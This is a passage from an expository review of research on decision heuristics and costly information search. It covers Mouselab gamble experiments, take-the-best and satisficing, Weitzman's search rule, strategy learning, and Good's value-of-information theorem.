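Both studies use Mouselab, a task that psychologists developed in the 1980s to trace how people make decisions. In the 2022 version, a person chooses one of six gambles. The screen shows a grid with a column for each gamble and a row for each of four possible outcomes. The computer will draw one outcome at random, and the person can see how likely each one is. Each of the 24 cells hides what a gamble pays if a particular outcome occurs. The person can click on a cell to reveal it for a fixed fee, and can choose a gamble at any time. The clicks record lookups that would otherwise happen unseen in the person's memory.

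The task translates directly into a metalevel decision process. The computations are clicks, and the belief state is what the person currently expects from each gamble. In the 2022 study, the payoffs follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points. If $p_o$ is the probability of outcome $o$ and $v_{o,g}$ is what gamble $g$ pays in it, the gamble's expected value and the variance around it are

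$$\mu_g=\sum_{o\,\text{ seen}}p_o\,v_{o,g},\qquad s_g^2=\sigma^2\sum_{o\,\text{ unseen}}p_o^2.$$

Suppose the outcomes have probabilities of .70, .15, .10 and .05, and $\sigma$ is 75. Before any clicks, each gamble has an expected value of 0 with a standard deviation of 54. If the person reveals a gamble's payoff for the most probable outcome and finds 120, its expected value becomes 84 and the standard deviation falls to 14. Clicking on the least probable outcome instead would have left the standard deviation at about 54.

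Revealing a payoff for an outcome with probability $p$ changes the gamble's expected value by a random amount with a standard deviation of $p\sigma$. This helps most when the gamble is tied with the best alternative, when the click's one-step value is $p\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $.4\,p\sigma$. No click on that outcome is worth more in any later belief state. Hay and colleagues proved a condition for stopping at once, which implies that the person should choose without clicking if the fee is above $.4\,p\sigma$ for the most probable outcome. If the fee is lower, at least one click is worthwhile. In the example, this threshold is 21 points.

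### A first attempt, with an estimated cost

Lieder and colleagues used seven gambles and charged no fee for clicks. They assumed that each click took time and effort worth about 3 cents, a value they chose so that their model would click roughly as often as their participants. A learning algorithm then approximated the best policy for low stakes, with payoffs from 1 to 25 cents, and for high stakes, with payoffs up to $9.99. In half the games one outcome had a probability of at least .85, and in the other half no outcome had a probability above .40.

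When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the others, the policy always revealed all seven payoffs for that outcome and chose the option with the highest. Lieder and colleagues call this take-the-best. When the stakes were low and the probabilities were similar, the policy chose without revealing any payoffs in 56% of games and used take-the-best in 20%. In the remaining 24%, it used a strategy that nobody had reported before, which also looks only at the most probable outcome but stops as soon as it finds a high enough payoff, about 15 cents on average. This strategy is called satisficing take-the-best because it combines take-the-best with Simon's satisficing.

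The researchers then had 200 people play 20 games each. The table shows how often people used five strategies:

| Strategy | Low stakes, one outcome dominates | Low stakes, similar probabilities | High stakes, one outcome dominates | High stakes, similar probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 45% | 11% | 39% | 6% |
| Satisficing take-the-best | 14% | 15% | 7% | 5% |
| Blind choice | 11% | 13% | 4% | 4% |
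| All payoffs for the two most probable outcomes | 3% | 10% | 3% | 9% |
| All payoffs | 2% | 4% | 3% | 8% |

People used the new strategy, and used it more when less was at stake, as the model predicted. They also used take-the-best far more often when one outcome dominated. The model matched people's behavior much less well at high stakes. There, the computed policy revealed about 24 of the 28 payoffs and never used take-the-best, whereas people used take-the-best in 39% of the high-stakes games with a dominant outcome. Raising the stakes added 19.6 clicks per game in the model but only 3.4 among participants.

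The low-stakes policy may also not have been optimal. Low-stakes payoffs had a standard deviation of at most 7.2 cents, and no outcome had a probability above .97, so a click was never worth more than .4 × .97 × 7.2, or 2.8 cents. If each click cost 3 cents, the best policy was to choose without clicking in every one of these games. The computed policy instead made 4.3 clicks on average, costing about 13 cents in total, as much as an average gamble paid. Unless the article misstates the cost, take-the-best and its satisficing variant were too expensive in these games. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how close their algorithm came to the best policy, and that they had to fit the cost to people's behaviour. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people use satisficing take-the-best than that people should use it.

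### Fifty environments with a real fee

Krueger and colleagues dealt with the cost problem by charging 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points per click. They combined these fees with two levels of stakes ($\sigma$ of 75 or 150) and five settings for the outcome probabilities, from one outcome usually being far more likely than the others to all four being about equally likely. This gave 50 environments. For each one, they computed a policy with Bayesian metalevel policy search, the method that had come close to the optimum in tests on smaller problems. They also recruited 2,368 people online and assigned about 47 to each environment. Each person made 20 decisions and received a bonus based on their points.

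To identify the strategies the computed policies followed, the researchers recorded each decision as a grid of ones and zeros, with a one for each revealed cell. They sorted the rows from the most to the least probable outcome and the columns by how much of each gamble the person had seen, so that decisions following the same strategy on different gambles would look alike. They then grouped similar grids using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

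The policies' decisions fell into four groups:

| Strategy | Cells revealed |
|---|---|
| Take-the-best | All six payoffs for the most probable outcome, and no others |
| Weighted adding | Nearly all the cells, typically about 19 of the 24 |
| Satisficing take-the-best | One to five payoffs for the most probable outcome, the last being the highest |
| Extended satisficing take-the-best | Some or all payoffs for the most probable outcome, then some for less probable outcomes |

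People's decisions fell into the same four groups and a fifth, blind choice, which the computed policies never used.

Weighted adding multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results, as expected-value theory prescribes. The extended strategy approximates this with fewer lookups. Suppose the two most probable outcomes have probabilities of .55 and .30. Gamble A pays 130 in the first and gamble B pays 118, so their expected values based on that outcome alone are 71.5 and 64.9. The person then looks up the second outcome for these two gambles only, and finds −40 for A and 50 for B. The expected values become 59.5 and 79.9, and the person switches to B. Later information can therefore reverse a preference based on earlier information, which cannot happen with take-the-best.

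The number of groups was partly the researchers' choice. They settled on four for the model and five for people because larger numbers produced groups that looked redundant. The grids also leave out the order of the clicks, so the clustering alone cannot show that anyone stopped because a payoff was high enough. Krueger and colleagues therefore counted the strategies using explicit definitions, under which a search was satisficing take-the-best only if the last payoff was the highest seen. This is a weak test for short searches, because someone who stopped after one click would always meet it, and someone who stopped after two clicks for no reason would meet it half the time.

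### Why satisficing is optimal here

The satisficing strategy is less surprising in light of Weitzman's rule for opening boxes. Suppose one outcome is practically certain. Each gamble is then a box with one unknown payoff, and the fee is the price of opening it. All the boxes have the same reservation price, so the person should open them in any order and take the first payoff above that price. (The person can also take a gamble unseen, as in Doval's version of the problem, but with six gambles this almost never changes the best policy.)

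Weitzman's formula gives these results for the payoffs in the 2022 study:

| Standard deviation of payoffs | Fee per click | Payoff that is high enough | Chance of stopping before the sixth gamble | Mean number of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 137 | 16% | 5.5 |
| 75 | 8 | 65 | 66% | 3.8 |
| 150 | 1 | 313 | 9% | 5.7 |
| 150 | 8 | 184 | 44% | 4.6 |

When clicks cost little, the threshold for stopping is so high that the person usually opens all six boxes, and an observer would classify this as take-the-best. A person following the same rule usually stops early when clicks cost more, which the observer would classify as satisficing take-the-best. At least in this simple case, the two strategies are one policy with different thresholds. Economists had known the principle since 1979. The new finding was that it applies to this task and that people's clicks often fit it.

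### Two strategies called take-the-best

Take-the-best in the Mouselab task is not quite the heuristic that Gigerenzer and Goldstein described. A person using the original goes on to the next cue whenever one fails to discriminate between the options. This almost never happens in the Mouselab task, because there are about 1,000 possible payoffs and two gambles hardly ever tie for the highest. The most probable outcome therefore nearly always settles the choice. A person using take-the-best reveals the six payoffs for that outcome every time, so their search is sparse because they ignore the other 18 payoffs, not because they stop early. A person using satisficing take-the-best does stop early, but they stop searching among the options, like Simon's house seller, rather than among the cues.

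The guarantee from the noncompensatory theorem does not carry over either. With yes/no payoffs, an outcome with a probability of .80 would outweigh the other three together, but with numerical payoffs the other three can easily reverse the choice. Suppose gamble A pays 100 in the most probable outcome and gamble B pays 90, so take-the-best chooses A. If A pays −100 in all the other outcomes and B pays 100, A's expected value is 60 and B's is 92. Ignoring the other outcomes is sensible only if such reversals are too rare or too small to be worth the fees for finding them.

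The computed policies therefore show that information cost leads to a close relative of take-the-best, rather than the original, in a task where the person knows the weight of every reason in advance. Both heuristics base the choice on one reason.

### How people responded to the environment

People changed strategies in much the same way as the computed policies did:

| Environment | Computed policies | Participants |
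|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | Less satisficing take-the-best, more of the extended strategy | Same direction |
| One outcome more dominant | More take-the-best | Same direction |
| Outcomes about equally likely | Mostly the extended strategy | Often blind choice |
| No fee | Usually weighted adding | Some weighted adding, but more of the extended strategy |
| Fee rising from 1 to 8 | Less take-the-best and less of the extended strategy, more satisficing take-the-best | Same direction |

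Charging 1 point per click instead of nothing reduced the number of clicks participants made by a full standard deviation. Each later doubling of the fee reduced it by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, though the last two reductions were not statistically significant on their own. Doubling the stakes increased the number of clicks by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The policies also made fewer clicks when one outcome dominated, but among participants this effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

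Krueger and colleagues ran their model on the same decisions that each participant faced, and measured how well the two agreed on strategy using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only .16 among the four main strategies. So although people used roughly the right mix of strategies in each environment, they often did not use the right one for a given decision.

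Part of this disagreement would occur between any two noisy decision makers. The best number of clicks depends on the payoffs that happen to appear, and two people with the same threshold can click on different gambles first. The researchers allowed for this by running the model 1,000 times on each decision.

### How far people fell short

Across all conditions, participants made an average of 3.80 fewer clicks than the model and earned 57.1% as many points. To explain the difference, Krueger and colleagues measured reward, before subtracting click fees, as a share of the highest expected reward available with perfect information. The losses they report imply that the model reached about 89% of this maximum and participants about 54%, or 60.9% of the model's share.

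They divided this gap into four parts, and repeated the analysis without the 394 people who chose blindly in more than half of their decisions:

| Source of the gap | All participants | Without frequent blind choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodelled cost of clicking | 23.0% | 15.2% |
| Not choosing the best gamble given what they had seen | 6.8% | 13.4% |
| Using a different strategy from the model | 63.0% | 62.2% |
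| Using the same strategy but clicking on the wrong cells | 7.2% | 9.2% |

The first part allows for the effort of moving the mouse and thinking about each number. With an extra penalty of 2.1 points per click, the model would gather as much information as people did, and its reward would fall by only 9.0%. The 3.80 extra clicks it made without this penalty therefore added little to its reward. People also made good use of what they saw, choosing the gamble with the highest expected value 90.2% of the time.

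The largest loss came from the choice of strategy, and more than half of that loss, or 37.2% of the whole gap, came from people who chose blindly when they should have looked at something. Whether this was irrational depends on how much effort clicking took on top of the fee. Suppose the most probable outcome has a probability of .30 and $\sigma$ is 75. The first click is then worth about 9 points, just above the highest fee of 8. If the effort of clicking is equivalent to another 2.1 points, a blind choice is the best policy. But at half that fee, or at high stakes, looking would still be better. Effort of this size can therefore justify blind choices only in a small part of the experiment.

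However, the analysis applies the same extra cost to everyone, though people surely differ. A participant who wanted to finish quickly may have found each click far more costly than 2.1 points, and that person's blind choices would appear in the table as poor strategy selection. Excluding the frequent blind choosers raises the average from 60.9% to 71.2% of the model's reward. Choosing the wrong strategy still accounts for about the same share of the remaining gap, so a few hurried participants cannot fully explain it.

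People waited 2.92 seconds before the first click and 0.81 seconds before each later one, and those who waited longer went on to click less. Krueger and colleagues take the long first pause as a sign that people choose a strategy before carrying it out. The computed policy has no such stage, because it selects each action anew after every click.

The 2024 article's abstract similarly concludes that people generally make good use of their limited cognitive resources but do not always fully exploit the structure of the environment. It omits the preprint abstract's claim that people tend to collect too little information. The omission seems reasonable, since nobody knows how much of the shortfall in search was a mistake and how much was a response to effort that the fee did not include.

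### Simple strategies without a fee

A cost of information can produce simple strategies, and so can a limit on the complexity of the rule that a decision maker learns. *Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) imposes the second constraint. In its example, a decision maker chooses between two films, one with a higher rating on a trusted website and the other with a well-known director and an Oscar. The decision maker sees these features at no cost, but has to learn how much weight to give each one.

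Their model, called bounded meta-learned inference, practises on many comparison problems of the same general kind and learns a procedure for handling new ones. This is the "meta-learned" part. It is "bounded" because a more complex procedure incurs a penalty. The strategy it ends up with depends on what it knows about the features beforehand:

- If it knows which features matter most, it relies on a single one.
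- If it knows only whether each feature counts for or against an option, it gives them all equal weight, as tallying does.
- If it knows neither, it learns a weighted combination of several features.

Someone who knows the direction of each feature but has no idea which matters more should expect them all to matter equally, so equal weighting makes sense even without a limit on complexity. One-reason decisions need a further explanation. Suppose three features each have a weight that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Once the person knows their order of importance, the expected weights are .75, .50 and .25. The second and third features still matter, and when features are numerical, a big difference on either can outweigh a small difference on the first. A penalty on complexity gives the person a reason to ignore them anyway.

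Binz and colleagues tested these predictions in three experiments in which people compared two options with numerical features. People's strategies changed with their prior knowledge, as the model predicted. The model also explained several features of their choices that rival theories could not.

Bounded meta-learned inference and the Mouselab studies assume different constraints, so they make different predictions about what should make people more frugal. In the Mouselab model, people already know every weight, and they look up less when the fee for information rises. Bounded meta-learned inference has no fee, and people drop features when they learn the order of importance. Someone who relies on one reason could be responding to a fee or to knowledge of that order, and a record of which reason they used would not distinguish the two.

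*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a later model that learns its expectations about the world from realistic problems generated by language models. In each condition of the experiments by Binz and colleagues, the model used the same heuristic as people did. The structure of the decision problem determined which heuristic they used.

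## Do people look up fewer cues when information costs more?

People do look up fewer cues when information costs more, but they often keep buying cues after another cue is no longer worth the fee. Most of the evidence comes from a stock-market game that the psychologist Arndt Bröder used in 2000. A person sees two fictional companies and must predict which one's shares will be more profitable. The computer hides several yes/no cues, such as whether a company has financial reserves, and reveals each one for a fee.

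Newell and Shanks (2003), in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, found that people bought fewer cues when cues cost more relative to the reward for a correct prediction. They gave 16 people four cues with validities of .80, .75, .70 and .69. Each person made 60 predictions with all the cues on display, and then 120 in which each cue cost 1p. In those 120, half the people earned 5p for a correct prediction and bought an average of 1.36 cues per prediction. The other half earned 10p and bought an average of 2.54.

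The difference is in the right direction, but both groups bought too many cues. The best cue distinguished the companies in 64 of the 120 pairs, so buying it raised the probability of a correct prediction by about 64/120 × (.80 − .50), or .16. That is worth 1.6p when the reward is 10p, but only 0.8p when the reward is 5p, which is less than the cue's price. Buying the weaker cues as well doesn't help, so the most profitable policy in the 5p group was to guess every time. In the 10p group it was take-the-best, and people using it would have bought 1.73 cues per prediction. Two people in the 5p group guessed on most trials. They came closest to the most profitable policy, although Newell and Shanks correctly count their behaviour as inconsistent with take-the-best.

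### Which of take-the-best's rules do people break?

Newell and Shanks ran two more experiments with a 5p reward, in which they told people how the cues ranked in usefulness. In the last one they also removed chance, so the company with the better evidence always won.

| | 5p reward | 10p reward | 5p, cue order given | 5p, cue order given, no chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 8 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
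| Cues bought per prediction | 1.36 | 2.54 | 2.39 | 1.95 |
| Cues bought under the most profitable policy | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| People who tended to buy cues in order of validity | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Trials on which people bought another cue after one had discriminated | 15% | 64% | 44% | 25% |

The last row leaves out trials on which people bought nothing.

Few people followed the search rule when they had to work out the cue order themselves, which was hard because the validities were so close together. Most followed it once they knew the order. The ten people in the second experiment who bought cues in the right order varied widely in how often they broke the stopping rule, buying more cues than take-the-best allows on from 2% to 82% of trials, depending on the person.

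Some participants who kept buying cues said that the random element bothered them, because a company with a "yes" on every cue could still lose. Removing chance reduced the extra purchases but did not eliminate them, even though these purchases were now plainly unprofitable. Newell and Shanks calculated that over the 120 trials, take-the-best would earn £3.50, guessing £3.00, buying one extra cue each time £2.49, and buying all four cues £1.20. One participant who bought every cue made £0.75, while another who followed take-the-best made £3.47 with the same accuracy.

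Newell and Shanks say that 75% of participants followed take-the-best in this last experiment. That percentage appears to be based only on the 16 people who both searched in order and rated the cues' usefulness correctly, and it includes one person who guessed on 86% of trials. Of all 24 participants, 11 (46%) passed the tests for both searching and stopping.

People's decision rule is harder to identify, because take-the-best and a rule that weighs all the cues usually choose the same company. In the version without chance, the two rules disagreed on eight pairs, and take-the-best was wrong on all of them. When people had to buy cues on a computer, 11 of the 24 got all eight pairs wrong. When the same people saw these pairs on paper, with every cue visible and free, only two did. Many people who relied on one cue when they had to pay for it therefore weighed several when the cues were free.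 The paper version also displayed the cues differently, so the price may not explain the whole difference.

Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003), in *Empirical tests of a fast-and-frugal heuristic*, made the game longer, with six cues at 1p each and a 7p reward. Most people were frugal, but only a third behaved in a way that fitted all three rules. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, gives the results for each rule in the final third of the experiment:

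- **Search.** The vast majority of the 24 participants looked up cues in order of validity.
- **Stopping.** A third always stopped at the first discriminating cue. The others did so 70% of the time.
- **Decision.** Take-the-best predicted every choice of half the participants, and about 80% of the choices of the other half.

In a second experiment, Newell and colleagues offered only two cues, and the weaker one could never outweigh the stronger. Some people still paid for the weaker cue after the stronger one had distinguished between the options. Of the later reviews, *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) puts their share at 38%, and *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making* (Hausmann and Läge, 2008) puts it at 32%.

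### Thrift or adaptation?

In Bröder's original study, about 65% of participants made choices that fitted take-the-best when information was expensive, compared with about 15% when it was cheap or free. But take-the-best was easy to follow, because participants knew the cues' validities and could buy cues only in order of validity.

Bröder and Newell raise another objection to the early studies from both their laboratories. People may simply dislike spending money, in which case they would buy fewer cues at a higher price even if the cues were still worth buying. To test this, Bröder and colleagues kept the price of a cue constant and changed the payoffs, so that extra cues earned back their cost in some conditions but not in others. Across 11 conditions, the share of people who used take-the-best rose with its expected payoff relative to a strategy that weighs all the cues (a correlation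 of .83). A dislike of spending can't explain this, because the price didn't change.

The correlation describes groups, but individuals varied a great deal. In every condition, a significant percentage of people used the less profitable strategy. None of the 15 personality dimensions Bröder tested predicted who would do so.

Bröder and Newell also review an experiment in which people could buy cues in any order. With practice, they came to rank cues by success instead of validity. This breaks take-the-best's search rule, but it is a sensible response to cost because it favours cues that discriminate often.

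### Looking one step ahead

People who do weigh costs against benefits may still calculate imperfectly. *Costly Information Acquisition* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2006) tested a model called directed cognition, a variant of one-step search in which the person treats each search as the last one before deciding.

In their first experiment, 129 students played ten games with three projects each. One project paid $1 for certain. Each of the others paid a prize with a known probability and otherwise nothing, and the student had to inspect a project for $1 before taking it. These are the conditions of Weitzman's box problem, so the best policy is to inspect the project with the highest reservation price first. One game had these risky projects:

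| | Prize | Probability | Reservation price | One-step gain from inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $21 | .09 | $9.89 | $0.80 |
| Safer project | $10 | .76 | $8.68 | $5.84 |

A fully rational player starts with the long shot, like the company in Weitzman's example. A directed-cognition player starts with the safer project, which has the larger immediate gain. In the five games where the two models differed in this way, 63% of first moves followed directed cognition and 34% followed the rational model. In the other five games, both models had the same first move, and 74% of students made it.

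However, the mistake cost people little money. Starting with the safer project lowers expected earnings from $7.11 to $7.03 in the game above, and the loss is between 2 and 10 cents in all five games. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people choose what to inspect, but it doesn't show that they would stay short-sighted if they lost much more by it.

The second experiment was too complex for anyone to compute the rational policy, so it could not test the two models against each other. The 388 students played games in which each chose among eight goods with ten attributes apiece. A good paid the sum of its attribute values in cents, and some values were negative. Students could see the first attribute of each good and could open boxes to see the others, one at a time. Some games had a fixed time limit of between 10 and 49 seconds. In others, students had 25 minutes to play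 as many games as possible, so time spent on one game left less for the next.

Directed cognition is only partly short-sighted here, because a single search can open several boxes for the same good. If the good's expected value differs from that of the best alternative by $x$, and the boxes would change it by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected benefit is

$$w(x,\sigma)=\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right)-|x|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|x|}{\sigma}\right),$$

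where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Suppose a good is 51 cents behind the leader and the next three boxes have a combined standard deviation of 63.2 cents. Opening them is worth 7.5 cents, or 2.5 cents per box. The model always picks the search with the highest benefit per box, and moves on to the next game when no search is worth the time.

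The model predicted which of the 160 different games people would search most, with a correlation of .66. Gabaix and colleagues derived the cost of time for this prediction from what students expected to earn. Models in which people stop at a good enough option gave correlations of about zero. The model's estimate of the benefit of further search was also the best predictor of when people stopped.

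But people responded less sharply to these incentives than the model did. They opened 26 boxes per game, compared with the model's 16, and their searches varied only about half as much from game to game. They also tended to stop simply because they had already opened many boxes. They would have earned more by searching less in each game and playing more games. In the gambling experiment with 50 environments, by contrast, people searched too little.

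### One process with an adjustable threshold

All this could mean that people have several strategies and switch to a frugal one when information is expensive. In Lee and Cummins's 2004 model, as Hausmann and Läge describe it, people instead use a single strategy. They add up the evidence one cue at a time and stop when it reaches a threshold or when the remaining cues could no longer change the choice.

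The car buyer's mechanic, taxi driver and neighbour have accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70%, which give their opinions weights of 1.39, 1.10 and .85. A buyer with a threshold of 1 always stops after the mechanic, as a user of take-the-best would. A buyer with a threshold of 2 also needs to hear the taxi driver. If the two advisers agree, the total is 2.49 and the buyer stops, but if they disagree, it is only .29 and the buyer asks the neighbour. This policy was best when opinions were cheap. A buyer who lowers the threshold from 2 to 1 when prices rise will seem to have switched strategies, even though the process is the same.

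One way to separate the two accounts is to test whether the same person, at the same price, stops after a strong cue and continues after a weak one. Someone using take-the-best stops after either cue, while someone who always combines several cues continues after both. Choices alone can't separate the accounts, and neither can the average number of cues bought at each price.

Hausmann and Läge used bets on horse races to test whether people stop searching once they are confident enough. Each race had four horses and up to seven tipsters, and the screen showed how many of the last 100 winners a tipster had picked. A tip cost 30 Swiss francs in play money, and a winning bet paid 300. In the first stage, the researchers estimated how much confidence each of 22 people required by observing which tips made them stop searching. In the second stage, each person faced 20 new races. In ten of these,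 the first tipster's record was slightly above the person's threshold, so the threshold model predicts that they would stop after one tip. In the other ten, it was slightly below, so the model predicts that they would keep searching. Hausmann and Läge report that the model described people better than a rule of always stopping after one tip or a rule of always wanting more.

This counts against the idea that each person applies one fixed rule in every race. People might still switch strategies, though. Someone who looked at the first tip and then decided whether to rely on one reason or several would behave just like someone with a threshold. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers have to say beforehand what makes people switch, other than the strength of the cue they have just seen. Bröder and Newell accept that existing data don't settle the question. They add that a unified threshold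 model did better than take-the-best and a rival fixed strategy in one comparison that penalised the threshold model for its extra complexity.

A desire for confidence could explain why people buy useless cues. In the comparison of Essen with Bremen, the football cue couldn't change the answer or add to expected earnings, but it could raise the probability that Essen was correct from .91 to .985. A person who wants to feel 95% sure therefore has a reason to buy it. Lee and Cummins's version doesn't predict this purchase, because its second condition would end the search.

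A confidence threshold can also result from weighing costs and benefits. Suppose that in the horse races the next tipster's record is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the bettor treats that tip as the last. If the first tip is right with probability $v$, the next one raises the probability of winning by about $(1-v)^2/2$. A tip costs a tenth of the prize, so the next one is worth buying only if $v$ is below about .55. A bettor who stops above that level is following both a confidence threshold and a cost-benefit rule. The case for the cost-benefit account therefore depends on where people put their thresholds and whether they move them by the right amount when the price changes.

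### Learning when to be frugal

People in these games often start by using too much information. In the six-cue experiment by Newell and colleagues, buying all the cues left at most 1p of the 7p reward, while guessing earned 3.5p on average. People who realised that buying every cue was worse than guessing would have bought few cues from the first trial. Yet when Rieskamp reanalysed the data, a strategy that weighs all the cues predicted early choices better than take-the-best did, and take-the-best predicted choices better only in later trials.

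Rieskamp explains this with a theory of strategy learning from Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*. Each strategy $i$ has a strength $q(i)$, and the person picks strategies in proportion to their strengths:

$$p_t(i)=\frac{q_t(i)}{\sum_j q_t(j)},\qquad q_t(i)=q_{t-1}(i)+r_{t-1}(i)\ \text{ if the person used } i.$$

Here $r$ is the payoff from the last trial, minus the cost of the cues. The person never has to calculate costs in advance, because an expensive strategy earns less and so gains strength more slowly. In Rieskamp's average estimates for the six-cue experiment, take-the-best starts with a strength of about 52 and the weighing strategy with about 74. If the person then makes ten correct predictions with take-the-best, buying one cue each time, its strength grows by 60 and the probability of using it rises from 41% to 60%.

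Rieskamp and Otto tested the theory by giving people feedback on 168 choices between two investments. For one group, the best choice depended only on the most valid cue that differed between the investments. For the other, it depended on several cues together. With feedback, the first group chose in line with take-the-best increasingly often, while the second group did so less often.

The theory also predicts that habits will be hard to break, since a strategy builds up a lot of strength over many trials. Bröder and Schiffer found such habits in 2006, when they changed the payoffs halfway through 160 decisions. In Rieskamp's reanalysis, only 27% of people weighed several cues after a change that made this profitable, compared with 70% of those who had faced these payoffs from the start. After the opposite change, 65% used take-the-best, compared with 77% of those who had faced those payoffs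 from the start. These figures suggest that take-the-best is harder to give up, but Bröder and Newell conclude from the original analysis that weighing several cues is. That analysis included more kinds of weighing strategy, so which habit looks stronger depends on which strategies the researchers include.

Rieskamp and Otto's learner finds the strategy that works best on average, and can't use one strategy for one kind of problem and another for the next. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn to predict how well each strategy will do from visible features of a problem, such as the range of possible payoffs. The person then chooses the strategy $s$ with the highest value of

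$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid s,\text{problem}]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[T\mid s,\text{problem}],$$

where $U$ is the reward, $T$ is the time the strategy takes and $\gamma$ is what a unit of time is worth, which the person estimates from their recent earnings. Now and then the person also tries a strategy whose value is still uncertain.

When Lieder and Griffiths fitted both theories to Rieskamp and Otto's data, the simpler one did better. This is unsurprising because each group in that experiment faced only one kind of problem. The evidence for the more complex theory comes from people who faced a mix of problems. In one experiment, 100 people learned two methods of sorting lists. One method was faster for long lists in nearly reverse order, and the other was faster for short or nearly sorted lists. Afterwards, 83% of people matched the method to the list more than half the time, which a learner who tracks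 only averages could not do.

Two further experiments tested whether people learn how much to look up. In the first, 100 people had a limited time to choose among gambles with hidden payoffs, and examining the payoffs took more time than it was worth. The share of problems in which they looked at any payoff fell from 37% to 19%. They earned more points per second without earning fewer per decision.

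These people may have lost interest, so Lieder and Griffiths also tried the reverse. They first let people play for high stakes, which made small gambles a waste of time, and then made the small gambles the only way to win anything. The average number of payoffs people looked up rose from 5.0 to 6.4 in small gambles and fell from 3.0 to 2.5 in gambles where they could only lose. These averages exclude 57 of the 201 participants, who failed a check on whether they had understood the stakes. The remaining participants still chose without looking at any payoffs in about 40% of the small gambles.

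## Can ignoring cues be right even when they are free?

A decision maker with well-defined probabilities, who updates them correctly, can't expect to do worse by reading a free cue. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Yet take-the-best has often predicted better than methods that use every cue, in tests where every cue was free. If ignoring cues improves predictions by itself, we don't need information costs to explain why simple heuristics work.

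### Good's theorem

Let $a^*$ be the option that looks best now, and let $E$ be a free cue with possible results $e$. For any option $a$, the expected payoffs after the different results average out to the present one, so $\sum_e P(e)\,\mathbb{E}[U_a\mid e]=\mathbb{E}[U_a]$. A person who reads the cue and then takes the best option can therefore expect

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a\mathbb{E}[U_a\mid e]\;\ge\;\sum_e P(e)\,\mathbb{E}[U_{a^*}\mid e]\;=\;\mathbb{E}[U_{a^*}]\;=\;\max_a\mathbb{E}[U_a].$$

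The inequality holds because, after each result, the best option is at least as good as $a^*$. Reading the cue is strictly better if some possible result would make another option better than $a^*$. Howard's value of information is therefore never negative, and ignoring a free cue is at best harmless.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- **The cue is free in every sense.** Time, effort and distress all count as costs.
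- **Reading the cue doesn't change the facts that determine the payoff.** If a seller sees the car buyer phoning a mechanic and raises the price, the call may leave the buyer worse off.
- **The person updates by conditionalisation.** The new probability of each state is its old probability given the result. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to evidence that is itself uncertain.
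- **The person has precise probabilities.** *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such people decide.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion clearly false as a general claim about informed decisions, then examines the proof's assumptions.

The expected payoff in the theorem depends on the person's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the car buyer knows that the mechanic is right 80% of the time. The neighbour is right only 60% of the time, but happens to have been right on nine of the ten purchases the buyer remembers, so the buyer puts the neighbour's accuracy at 90%. The neighbour now offers a free opinion. The buyer follows it whenever the two advisers disagree, expecting accuracy to rise from 80% to 90%, but it falls to 60%.

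This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the opinion was worth hearing according to the buyer's own probabilities. But the buyer would have done better to ignore it. The buyer mistakenly treated the neighbour's record in ten cases as the neighbour's true accuracy.

### The contest over 20 environments

Every method that learns from past cases risks the same mistake. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein published the best-known test of how much it matters. They collected 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates, each with between 11 and 395 objects. The task was always to say which of two objects had the higher value. They split each data set in half at random 1,000 times, each time letting every method learn from one half and testing it on pairs from the other.

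Take-the-best and Minimalist, which takes the cues in random order, looked up fewer than a third of the cues. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) lists the average accuracy on new pairs. For "yes/no cues", the researchers split every numerical cue at its median.

| Method | How it uses the cues | Yes/no cues | Original numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
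| Minimalist | First discriminating cue, in random order | 65% | – |
| Multiple regression | All, with fitted weights | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | All, with equal weights | 69% | – |
| Take-the-best | First discriminating cue, in order of validity | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | All, treated as independent | 73% | – |

With yes/no cues, take-the-best was three percentage points more accurate than regression, although regression had all the same information and more. The ranking was different on the pairs used for learning. In the data on homelessness in 50 US cities, for example, Gigerenzer and colleagues report that regression fitted the known cities best, but take-the-best predicted the new ones best.

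This result is weaker evidence for ignoring cues than it looks. Take-the-best was no longer more accurate than regression when both could use the original numbers. Splitting the numbers at the median discards information, which lowered regression's accuracy by eight points and take-the-best's by five. Naive Bayes, which uses every cue and adds up their log odds, was two points more accurate than take-the-best. A Bayesian network that also estimated the important dependencies between cues was about three points more accurate than take-the-best, but needed days of computing time.

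The contest shows that a person can ignore most cues and lose very little accuracy. But some methods that used all the cues did better, so it doesn't show that ignoring cues makes predictions accurate. Regression had trouble because of how it estimated the weights.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain this trouble by dividing a method's error into two parts. Bias is how far the method's estimates are from the truth on average. Variance is how much they change from one sample of past cases to another. For an estimate $\hat v$ of a true value $v$,

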